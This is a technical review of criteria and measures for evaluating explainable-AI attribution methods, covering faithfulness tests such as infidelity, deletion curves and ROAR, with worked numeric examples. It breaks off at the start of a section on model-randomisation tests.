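# Criteria for evaluating explainable AI methods: faithfulness, sufficiency, robustness, scalability and user satisfaction, and how each is measured

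## Explanation methods and the criteria proposed for judging them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. A deep neural network computes a prediction from millions of learned numbers, and people can't tell directly from those numbers why the model made it. An explanation method produces something a person can read, such as a heatmap over an image or a list of influential words. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. The most common kind of explanation in them was feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance. Most work on judging explanations concerns feature attribution.

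An attribution method produces a tidy heatmap whether a model reasons well or badly, and the heatmap may bear little relation to what the model computed. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria, which are properties a good explanation should have, and measures, which are formulas or procedures for quantifying a criterion. Robustness, for example, is a criterion that can be measured in many ways.

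A feature is one part of an input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table. An input x has d features, x₁ to x_d. The score s(x) is the single number to be explained, usually the probability or raw output that the model gives to the class it predicts for x. Scores of altered inputs use that same class. An attribution φ is a list of d numbers, one per feature, and a saliency map is an attribution for an image, shown as a heatmap. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so "removing" a feature means replacing it with a stand-in value. The baseline b is the set of stand-in values, such as black pixels, a blurred copy of the image, or the average of the data.

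### How the common methods work

Gradient saliency is the earliest gradient-based method and the one that needs the least computation. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, usually ignoring the sign: φᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|. A large value means that a tiny change in the feature would move the score a lot, but saliency can miss the effect of larger changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a one-feature model with score s(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), explained at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.993, but by x = 1 the curve has flattened and its slope is only 0.034. Saliency therefore rates the feature as nearly irrelevant, although the feature produced the whole score.

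In deep networks the gradient also fluctuates sharply between inputs that look the same, which makes saliency maps speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. More noise makes the map steadier but less specific to the input.

Integrated gradients deals with the flattened curve. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, adds up the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

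φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 steps. On the one-feature example with baseline 0, it returns 0.993, the full change in the score. However, the result depends on the baseline, which the user must choose.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces several coarse grids, each recording where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score over that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Because the grids are coarse, the result shows regions and cannot single out pixels.

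The remaining four methods, at least in their basic forms, alter the input and record how the score changes, without using gradients. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and assigns each position the resulting drop in score. RISE scores many randomly masked copies of the image. A pixel's attribution is, in effect, the average score of the copies that left it visible.

LIME also samples altered copies of the input, but then fits a simple model to them, typically a linear one with few features. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients of the simple model are the attributions. Somebody has to choose what counts as close, and different choices give different explanations.

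SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their real values one at a time, in random order. Each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

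The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. With d features there are 2^d scores, which is generally infeasible to compute beyond about 20 features. SHAP is a family of methods that avoid computing all of them. KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to them, so it is closely related to LIME with one particular weighting. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the exact values quickly.

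Computing Shapley values also requires choosing how to handle absent features. A program can fill them in from a baseline, or it can average over the values that usually accompany the present features. When features are correlated, as they nearly always are, the two methods give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

### Completeness

Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values share a property that most of the other methods lack. Their attributions add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline:

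Σᵢ φᵢ = s(x) − s(b)

This is completeness, also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. Shapley values satisfy it because, in any one order, the switches take the score step by step from s(b) to s(x), so the changes sum to the difference, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Integrated gradients satisfy it by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. KernelSHAP imposes the equation as a constraint on its regression. Sarpong and Commey report that LIME satisfies completeness only under particular conditions, and that saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE do not satisfy it in general.

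Completeness lets a user read attributions as shares of the score, which is convenient for a credit decision, for example, but it fixes only their total. Suppose a model multiplies two features, s = x₁x₂, and the input is (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both attributions are complete and free of error, but they explain the prediction relative to different baselines. Completeness is also a poor test for comparing methods, since some satisfy it by construction whatever the model does.

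### Why there is seldom a correct explanation to compare with

In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of evaluation measures, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out that checking an attribution against the truth would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. A researcher who already knew that reasoning would have little need for the attribution.

A person cannot tell whether a heatmap explains a model's decision accurately just by looking at it. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlights the branch. The model may really use the branch, in which case the explanation is accurate and the model is flawed, or it may use the bird, in which case the explanation method has failed. A heatmap that highlights the bird could also be wrong, but few people would think to question it.

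One substitute is to have people mark the relevant part of each input and compare the attribution with their marks. This shows what a person would have used, which may not be what the model used. Another is to plant features for the model to rely on. Researchers build an artificial dataset in which only certain features carry information, or insert a tell-tale word into training texts and confirm that the trained model depends on it, and then check whether the attribution finds the planted features. Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 publications that propose a test against a dataset with reference explanations, more than for any other type of measure, though the count includes both human marks and planted features. Tests with planted features are more convincing than comparisons with human marks, but they don't show whether a method that finds an artificial shortcut will do as well on a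 model trained without one.

Another difficulty would remain even with full access to the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a model small enough to write out, with four binary features. The input to explain is 1111, with all features present, and the baseline is 0000.

| Features present | Scores |
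|---|---|
| Four | 1111 = 20 |
| Three | 0111 = 8; 1011 = 17; 1101 = 18; 1110 = 19 |
| Two | 1100 = 1; 1001 = 5; 0011 = 6; 0110 = 7 |
| One | 0 for each |
| None | 0000 = 0 |

The digits stand for features 1 to 4 in order, so 0111 is the input with feature 1 removed. The table omits 1010 and 0101 because Shanklin and colleagues never use them in their comparisons. The model is not unusual, since adding a feature never lowers the score and dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities.

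Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature example to show that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other feature. Yet feature 1 alone scores 0, and features 1 and 2 together score only 1, while features 2 and 3 score 7 without it. Even though the model is fully known, there is no single correct list of four attributions. Occlusion would give 12, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 18, so it also fails the completeness criterion. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete specification, and that each measure fills in the rest differently.

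### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can test whether explanations work, or whether they have properties that working explanations should have, even when there is no correct explanation to compare them against. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted these evaluations into three levels, and their classification remains one of the most widely used.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with their intended users doing the real task, such as radiologists reading scans. Human-grounded evaluation uses laypeople and a simplified task that keeps the essential part of the real one. The experimenter may ask participants what they think of the explanations or measure how well they perform, and the two results can disagree. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the drop in the model's score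 when the top-ranked features are removed.

Evaluation gets much cheaper from the first level to the last, but the evidence also gets much less direct. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments for and against formal proxies. Proxies are fast and repeatable, and they can test thousands of parameter settings, too many for any user study. They also avoid a known bias: people tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises a method that accurately reports a model's strange behaviour. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that proxies work best once user studies have shown that people can interpret the kind of model in question. Without such a study, a proxy relies on a guess about what helps people.

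In practice, researchers mostly use evaluations that take little effort. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues examined, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved domain experts, or roughly one paper in twenty overall. These figures stop at 2020, when the share of papers with quantitative tests was rising slightly but the share with user studies had stayed near 20% for years.

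### Four lists of criteria

Evaluating explanations with proxies requires deciding which properties the proxies should stand for. Several groups have proposed lists of properties, and these lists overlap much more than their terminology suggests.

The longest of the well-known lists of criteria is the "Co-12" of Nauta and colleagues, twelve properties whose names begin with "Co". Six concern the content of an explanation. Correctness is "nothing but the truth" about the model, and completeness is "the whole truth". Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and continuity means that similar inputs get similar ones. Contrastivity is the ability to show why the model gave one output rather than another, and covariate complexity concerns whether the features in the explanation are meaningful to people. Three more properties concern presentation: compactness (size), composition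 (format and organisation) and confidence (whether the explanation includes information about its own certainty or the model's). The last three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what people already believe) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation).

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) thought twelve criteria were too many. They collected the formulas that papers actually use, rewrote them in one notation, and found that nearly all measured robustness, faithfulness, complexity or homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different subgroups. A bank's explanations would lack it if they were more accurate for men than for women. The Co-12 has no equivalent criterion because Nauta and colleagues treated fairness as a separate subject.

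Quantus, a software toolkit that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, sorts its measures for feature attributions into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. The last two describe how a measure works rather than a criterion for judging explanations. Randomisation measures scramble the model or the explained class, and axiomatic measures check a formal property such as completeness. Localisation measures assess plausibility by comparing an attribution with a region that a person would expect to matter.

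The broadest survey of the four is Dembinsky and colleagues' review, published in January 2026. They found 362 publications that each proposed a measure or a variant of one, merged the measures into 41 groups, and sorted the groups under seven "desiderata": parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Coverage means that the method can supply an explanation for every input or output. Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly, while consistency and coverage have two each and efficiency has one. This is partly because timing a program is easy, while there is no agreed way to measure fidelity.

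In the earlier preprint of the review, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) also matched their terms to those in older lists. The table below draws on that matching and adds the four groups from Subhash and colleagues. The left column gives a plain name for each criterion.

| Criterion | Co-12 | Quantus | Four groups | VXAI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: reflects what the model does | Correctness, completeness | Faithfulness, randomisation | Faithfulness or fidelity | Fidelity |
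| Robustness: changes little when the input changes slightly | Continuity | Robustness | Robustness or sensitivity | Continuity |
| Repeatability: same result when run again | Consistency | No category | No group | Consistency |
| Complexity: size and spread | Compactness, covariate complexity | Complexity | Complexity or compactness | Parsimony |
| Plausibility: matches what people expect | Coherence, contrastivity | Localisation | No group | Plausibility |
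| Scalability: cost and applicability as models grow | Left out | No category | No group | Efficiency |
| Satisfaction: users feel they understand | Left out | No category | No group | Left out |

The matches are approximate. For example, contrastivity is listed under plausibility because people expect explanations of different outputs to differ, but a lack of contrast could equally suggest that the method does not reflect the model. None of the four lists has "stability" as a heading. The word usually means robustness, though in some older lists it also covers repeatability.

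Several of these words also have other meanings elsewhere in the field. In the Co-12, "completeness" means how much of the model's behaviour an explanation captures, but an attribution can satisfy the completeness equation Σᵢ φᵢ = s(x) − s(b) without capturing much. "Sensitivity" is another name for the robustness group, where less is better, but in the theory of integrated gradients it is a desirable property, which requires that a feature that changes the prediction get a nonzero attribution. "Consistency" can mean the same result on every run, the same explanation for two different models that give the same outputs, or, in the theory behind SHAP, that a feature whose contribution grows must not lose attribution. A report of "high consistency" is therefore hard to interpret without a definition. Dembinsky and colleagues keep the first meaning and reject the second as a general requirement,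 because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons.

### What the lists leave out

Dembinsky and colleagues note that Johansson and colleagues listed scalability as a criterion in 2004, along with generality, the range of models to which a method applies. Nauta and colleagues excluded running time on the grounds that it does not directly influence the quality of an explanation. That is fair when a method gives the same result whether it runs slowly or quickly, but less convincing for Shapley values. Calculating them exactly is infeasible for most models, so the user gets an estimate from a sample of feature sets, and less computation means a larger error in the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues include both running time and range of application under efficiency, but they treat efficiency as a bonus to consider after the other criteria, and they found no measure for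 the range of models a method can handle.

Satisfaction is missing from all four lists, mostly for methodological reasons. Subhash and colleagues included only properties that a formula can express. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded papers whose only evaluation was human-centred, 93 of them at the abstract stage alone, and Quantus likewise consists of measures that need no participants. The Co-12 comes closest, with three user properties, but Nauta and colleagues focus on ways to assess even these without users and put their overview of user-study methods in a supplement.

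Users' reactions can still matter. Dembinsky and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people, and Subhash and colleagues regard their properties as a quick filter to apply before a user study. But they want the study to establish how well an explanation helps someone perform a task. Whether the person feels satisfied with it is a separate question that requires a different kind of instrument.

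## Faithfulness measured by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model, change the input and record what happens to the score, since anyone who can run a model can do that. But a researcher first has to decide how to interpret an attribution. For example, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model for which one attribution is (12, 3, 2, 1). These numbers could be predictions that removing feature 1 will lower the score by 12 points, removing feature 2 will lower it by 3, and so on. They could also be only a ranking of how much the score depends on each feature, from feature 1 (most) to feature 4 (least), in which case the sizes of the numbers mean nothing beyond their order.

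*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) writes ten published faithfulness measures in one notation and counts four that test the values in an attribution and six that test only their order. Sufficiency measures instead test whether the top features are enough by themselves to support the output.

### Whether the numbers predict score changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity. The evaluator draws a random change I, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by the sum of Iᵢφᵢ, and the model shows how far it really falls. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two:

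INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

A perfect explanation scores zero. In the formula, φᵢ is the effect per unit of change in feature i. Integrated gradients and Shapley values already include the distance from the baseline, so to compute their predicted drop, the evaluator sets Iᵢ to 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the others.

In the four-feature model, the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches the drops from removing one feature at a time, so its infidelity is 0. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) differs from those drops by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5.

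That perfect result holds only for removing one feature at a time. Here is how (12, 3, 2, 1) does on the four pairs whose scores are known:

| Features removed | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 19 | 256 |

Its infidelity is now 89.25. No attribution could reach zero on these pairs, because the drops for "1 and 2" and "3 and 4" add up to 33 while those for "1 and 4" and "2 and 3" add up to 28, although both sums cover each feature once. The lowest possible infidelity is about 1.6, reached for example by (6, 6.75, 9.5, 8.25), and every attribution that reaches it gives feature 3 a larger value than feature 1. Which feature comes out as more important therefore depends on what is removed.

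Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. The plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion when the evaluator sets one feature at a time to the baseline, and Shapley values when the evaluator removes random sets of features with a particular weighting by size. If the only change is to replace the whole input with the baseline, every attribution that satisfies completeness has zero infidelity. The evaluator's choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best.

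Yeh and colleagues' own experiments have this feature too. They removed random square patches from images and included an attribution computed to minimise infidelity for exactly those patches. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this attribution scored 0.04, against 0.25 for the gradient and 0.24 for integrated gradients. They acknowledge that it was bound to score best. The SmoothGrad results are more informative because SmoothGrad was not fitted to the test. It lowered infidelity in nearly every comparison, in one case from 4.12 to 1.84 on handwritten digits.

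They also checked whether explanations with low infidelity help people. They combined pictures of birds and frogs with written captions and trained two models, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen participants saw explanations and guessed whether the model was using the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
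| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so only the optimised attribution helped. The ranking matches the ranking by infidelity, but each percentage is based on 32 answers. The optimised attribution also had an advantage, because it was computed by removing the left or right half of the image, and participants had to distinguish between those same halves.

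Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation in place of the squared error. The evaluator fixes a subset size n, draws many random sets S of that size, and sets the features in each one to the baseline. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation, across those sets, between the summed attributions and the drop in the score:

corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , s(x) − s(x with S set to b) )

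The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. It ignores scale. Doubling the attribution to (24, 6, 4, 2) leaves the correlation for single features at 1 but raises infidelity from 0 to 39.5. This makes the correlation fairer to methods such as Grad-CAM, whose values are not in units of the score. However, it depends as much as infidelity does on what the evaluator removes. For (12, 3, 2, 1), the correlation is 1 when n = 1 and −0.82 over the four pairs in the table above.

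Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion subsets of just two pixels, so an evaluator can test only a tiny fraction of all possible subsets.

### Whether the score depends on the top-ranked features

A deletion curve tests how an explanation ranks features, not the values it assigns them. The evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records the model's score after each removal until none are left. If the ranking is good, the score should fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Samek and colleagues used an early version on images, replacing square regions with random pixels and averaging the drop in the score. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the area under the curve in their 2018 paper introducing RISE.

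For the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1), the score falls from 20 to 8, 6, 0 and 0, and the average after removal is 3.5. For (2, 1, 4, 3), which ranks features 3 and 4 highest, it falls from 20 to 18, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 4.75. The first ranking does better because it removes feature 1 first, which lowers the score by 12.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness with *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people have marked the snippets of text that support each answer. The measure itself doesn't use those marks. It takes the set R of features that the explanation names, deletes them, and records the drop:

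COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

Higher comprehensiveness is better. For (12, 3, 2, 1), the top two features give R = {1, 2}. Removing them leaves a score of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Removing features 3 and 4 instead leaves a score of 1 and gives a higher value, 19. Different rankings therefore score best on the deletion curve and on comprehensiveness here, although both measures remove the top features and track the fall in score. Comprehensiveness at two features does not include the score after the first removal.

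DeYoung and colleagues also average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so that the result depends less on one cut-off. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses a coarser variant that also averages over cut-offs but counts only whether the predicted class changes. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 would not affect that score if the class stayed the same.

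Comprehensiveness suits text, where a program can delete a word. For tables of numbers, Agarwal and colleagues included the prediction gap on important features, or PGI, in OpenXAI, their toolkit for evaluating explanations. As Shanklin and colleagues write it, the evaluator adds random noise to the k top-ranked features, leaves the others alone, and averages the absolute change in the score:

PGI_k = E [ |s(x) − s(x′)| ]

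Here x′ is the noisy copy, and the reported figure is the area under the curve of PGI against k, where larger is better. PGI uses the absolute value of the change because noise can raise or lower a score. If noise in an applicant's income raises the score by 0.1 half the time and lowers it by 0.1 the other half, the average change is zero but PGI is 0.1. A counterpart, PGU, adds the noise to the unimportant features instead.

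Redundancy can distort all of these measures. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the model to classify it as positive. Deleting one of them does not change the score, even if the model was using both. An explanation that names only "superb" would do badly, though nothing in it is false, and so would one that ranks "superb" first and an irrelevant word second. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) argues more broadly that removal tests check useful proxy properties but do not guarantee that an explanation matches the model's exact behaviour.

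### The out-of-distribution problem

The main objection to removal tests is that they can't distinguish the effect of losing important information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. A model trained on photographs has probably never seen one with a third of its pixels blacked out, so its score may fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the picture is strange. Only the first kind of drop is evidence about the explanation.

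Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. Hase and colleagues later argued that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on chance factors, such as its random initial weights. Users don't expect an explanation to depend on those factors.

A baseline can also carry information of its own. A network may have learned to associate large black areas with certain classes, even though black looks like "nothing" to a person. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave image models inputs consisting entirely of baseline. For most of the baselines they tried, the models still confidently predicted some class.

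A random ranking is a useful control. If removing pixels in random order lowers the score almost as fast as removing them in attribution order, the drop probably comes from the damage to the image and depends little on which pixels were removed.

### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It goes as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
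2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other shares and other attribution methods.

The new model is trained on altered images, so their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. If accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels must have held information that the rest of the image did not. According to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), deleting the pixels that several attribution methods ranked as most important reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the same number at random.

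It isn't clear that this result shows these widely used methods were unfaithful, because the retrained model is not the model they explained. Suppose a dataset has two identical features and the original model uses only the first, s = x₁. The attribution (1, 0) is then exactly right. When ROAR removes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂ and accuracy stays the same, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible result. ROAR measures whether the removed features held information that the rest of the data couldn't replace, whereas faithfulness concerns how a particular model used them. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for related reasons, since the framework covers only tests that query a fixed model.

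The shape of the removed region can also give the retrained model information about the image. If an attribution method picks out a bird precisely, the altered image contains a bird-shaped hole, and the new model can learn to recognise the hole. More precise outlines would then produce smaller drops in accuracy. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because every combination of attribution method and share of pixels removed needs its own training run.

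Rong and colleagues designed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022 to avoid retraining the model. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the image stays closer to a natural one and the outline of the removed area is harder to detect.

Realistic replacements have the opposite weakness, since they may not remove any information. Picard and colleagues give the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, so a faithful attribution highlights the snow. If the evaluator deletes the snow and uses an image generator to fill the gap, the generator will add more snow, the score will stay about the same, and the faithful attribution will look wrong. ROAD's averages are much cruder than a generator's output, but they can cause the same problem in the middle of a snowfield, where a deleted pixel's neighbours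 are also white.

### How the baseline changes rankings

Picard and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a convolutional network, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and each of 11 baselines. The baselines included added noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions that kept only part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed markedly from one baseline to another. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

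The instability has a more basic cause than strange images, since it also appears in a linear model, where a given change to a feature has the same effect at every input. For example, the model s = 3x₁ + x₂ gives a score of 8 at the input (1, 5). Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting feature 2 to zero lowers it by 5. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (3, 5), which ranks the features correctly for this test, while the gradient gives (3, 1), which ranks them incorrectly. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the score changes by an average of 1.5 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, whatever their original values. The gradient then ranks the features correctly and integrated gradients does not.

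In general, a zero baseline favours methods that rank features by weight times value, which for a linear model includes integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. Added noise makes the ranking depend on the weights alone, and Picard and colleagues conclude that it favours saliency and SmoothGrad. Their proof that these two methods minimise the deletion score needs a correction, because noise between 0 and 1 raises the score when the weight is positive. The result holds for the size of the change in the score, but not for a decrease. Even with this correction, the choice of baseline affects which methods do best.

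They also looked for a baseline that removes information without making the image strange. They measured strangeness as the distance from the model's internal representation of each altered image to the nearest representation of an ordinary image. No existing baseline did both well, and those that removed more information pushed images further from the training data. They proposed instead an artificial image, generated separately for each model, that brings the activations just before the final layer close to zero. It gave a better trade-off, though the procedure that generates it may not find the best image.

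They found that about 80% of the deletion score accumulated while the images still resembled the training data, because the score changes most in the first few steps. For insertion curves, which start from an empty image and add features back, about 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. This suggests that such images are a smaller problem for deletion than critics feared, and that the choice of what counts as "removed" is a larger one.

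### Masking inside a transformer

With a vision transformer, researchers can remove part of an image without replacing it. The model cuts the image into patches and combines information between them through a mechanism called attention. Attention masking blocks the chosen patches at that stage, so they contribute nothing to the computation and need no replacement colour.

Poolpol and colleagues compared this with ordinary replacement on breast MRI scans. Their dataset had 1,022 samples, 116 of them for testing, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They trained a transformer on the scans and removed patches in steps of 5%, following the order each attribution method gave. They either replaced the patches with a fixed value outside the scans' normal range ("black" or "white") or the lowest intensity in each image, or used attention masking. The table gives the area under the deletion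 curve for a random order and for three of the attribution methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
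| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Lower scores are better. Under black masking, Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from random order, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Under attention masking, the gap is 0.176. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two, from 0.347 to 0.336, so almost all of the increase in the gap comes from a higher score for the random order. With three classes, a model that has lost all information about the image would give each class a probability of about a third on average. The random order's score of 0.355 under black masking therefore suggests that a few black patches anywhere were enough to ruin the prediction, which left little room for the order of removal to matter.

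Poolpol and colleagues conclude that method rankings depend strongly on the type of replacement, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about separation from random. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places at the top by margins of 0.01 or less, well within the uncertainty. Poolpol and colleagues also write that methods perform much like random under fixed-intensity replacement. This is true of black but not of white, where Grad-CAM scored 0.332 against 0.409 for random. Filling with each image's lowest intensity produced a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as the gap with attention masking. Keeping replacement values within the normal range of the data may bring most of the benefit, which would be useful for models that aren't transformers.

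The study covers one task and one model, whose accuracy was only 57%. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness, since an explanation should describe a poor model as accurately as a good one. But attention masking may separate the methods more clearly without measuring their faithfulness correctly. Poolpol and colleagues take the wider separation as a sign of reliability, but they had no known correct explanations to check it against, and a scan with most of its patches missing is still unlike anything in the training data.

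The comparison also depends on whether the methods explain the same thing. Grad-CAM explains a particular class, while some attention-based methods produce one map for the whole prediction. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from its maps being specific to one class.

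### Methods trained to score well

If explanations are judged by their insertion and deletion curves, a developer can optimise those curves directly, without relying on theory. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, a method that trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network so that the original model gives a higher probability to the class it originally predicted. Because k varies, the network has to get the whole ranking right, not just the set of pixels above one cut-off.

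Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. They scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area, where higher is better. Averaged over four models, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for saliency. It came first on three of the models. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it came fifth with 0.395, well behind RISE at 0.532. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking without testing it on the image being explained, and sometimes predicts wrongly.

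To build DeepFaith, Guo and colleagues generate candidate explanations with existing methods, keep those that do well on ten faithfulness measures, and train a network on them. They also reward correlation between attributions and score changes during training. DeepFaith had the highest overall faithfulness on the same ten measures across 12 tasks. To justify the approach, they prove that if an attribution tracks the score changes as well as possible for every choice of feature sets, its ranking of features is also optimal on the six measures that test order.

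The proof requires such an attribution to exist, but none exists for the four-feature model. Removing feature 1 lowers the model's output more than removing feature 3, and removing feature 2 lowers it more than removing feature 4. Any attribution consistent with both facts must give features 1 and 2 a larger total than features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 14 points, less than the 19 points lost by removing features 3 and 4 together.

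Training on a measure changes what a good result means. When RISE does well on a deletion curve, that is some evidence that its way of estimating importance reflects the model, because the method could have failed. A good result for Ra-NEM, which is trained on the measure, mainly shows that the training worked. A user who wants a ranking whose top pixels preserve the prediction can reasonably prefer a method optimised for that, but the training will also reward rankings that do well because of flaws in the measure. If blanking out some pattern of pixels disrupts the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the picture, training on deletion curves pushes the network towards that pattern.

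Møller and colleagues checked for the narrowest form of this problem, overfitting to one kind of replacement. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three replacements, even though the test used zeros and blur. They also varied the replacement in the test itself, and Ra-NEM ranked first each time, with 0.466 for zeros, 0.429 for noise and 0.261 for blur. Their tables contain a reversal, although they describe the ranking of methods as stable. RISE beat integrated gradients on ConvNeXt with each of the three replacements, but scored lower (0.253 against 0.332) in the main results, which used zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

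All of these checks still remove pixels and measure how the score changes. Features planted in the training data, or attention masking on a transformer, would provide more independent evidence. Infidelity can't be used as an independent check on Ra-NEM, because Ra-NEM only ranks pixels and its values aren't meant to predict how far the score will fall.

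## Tests that randomise the model

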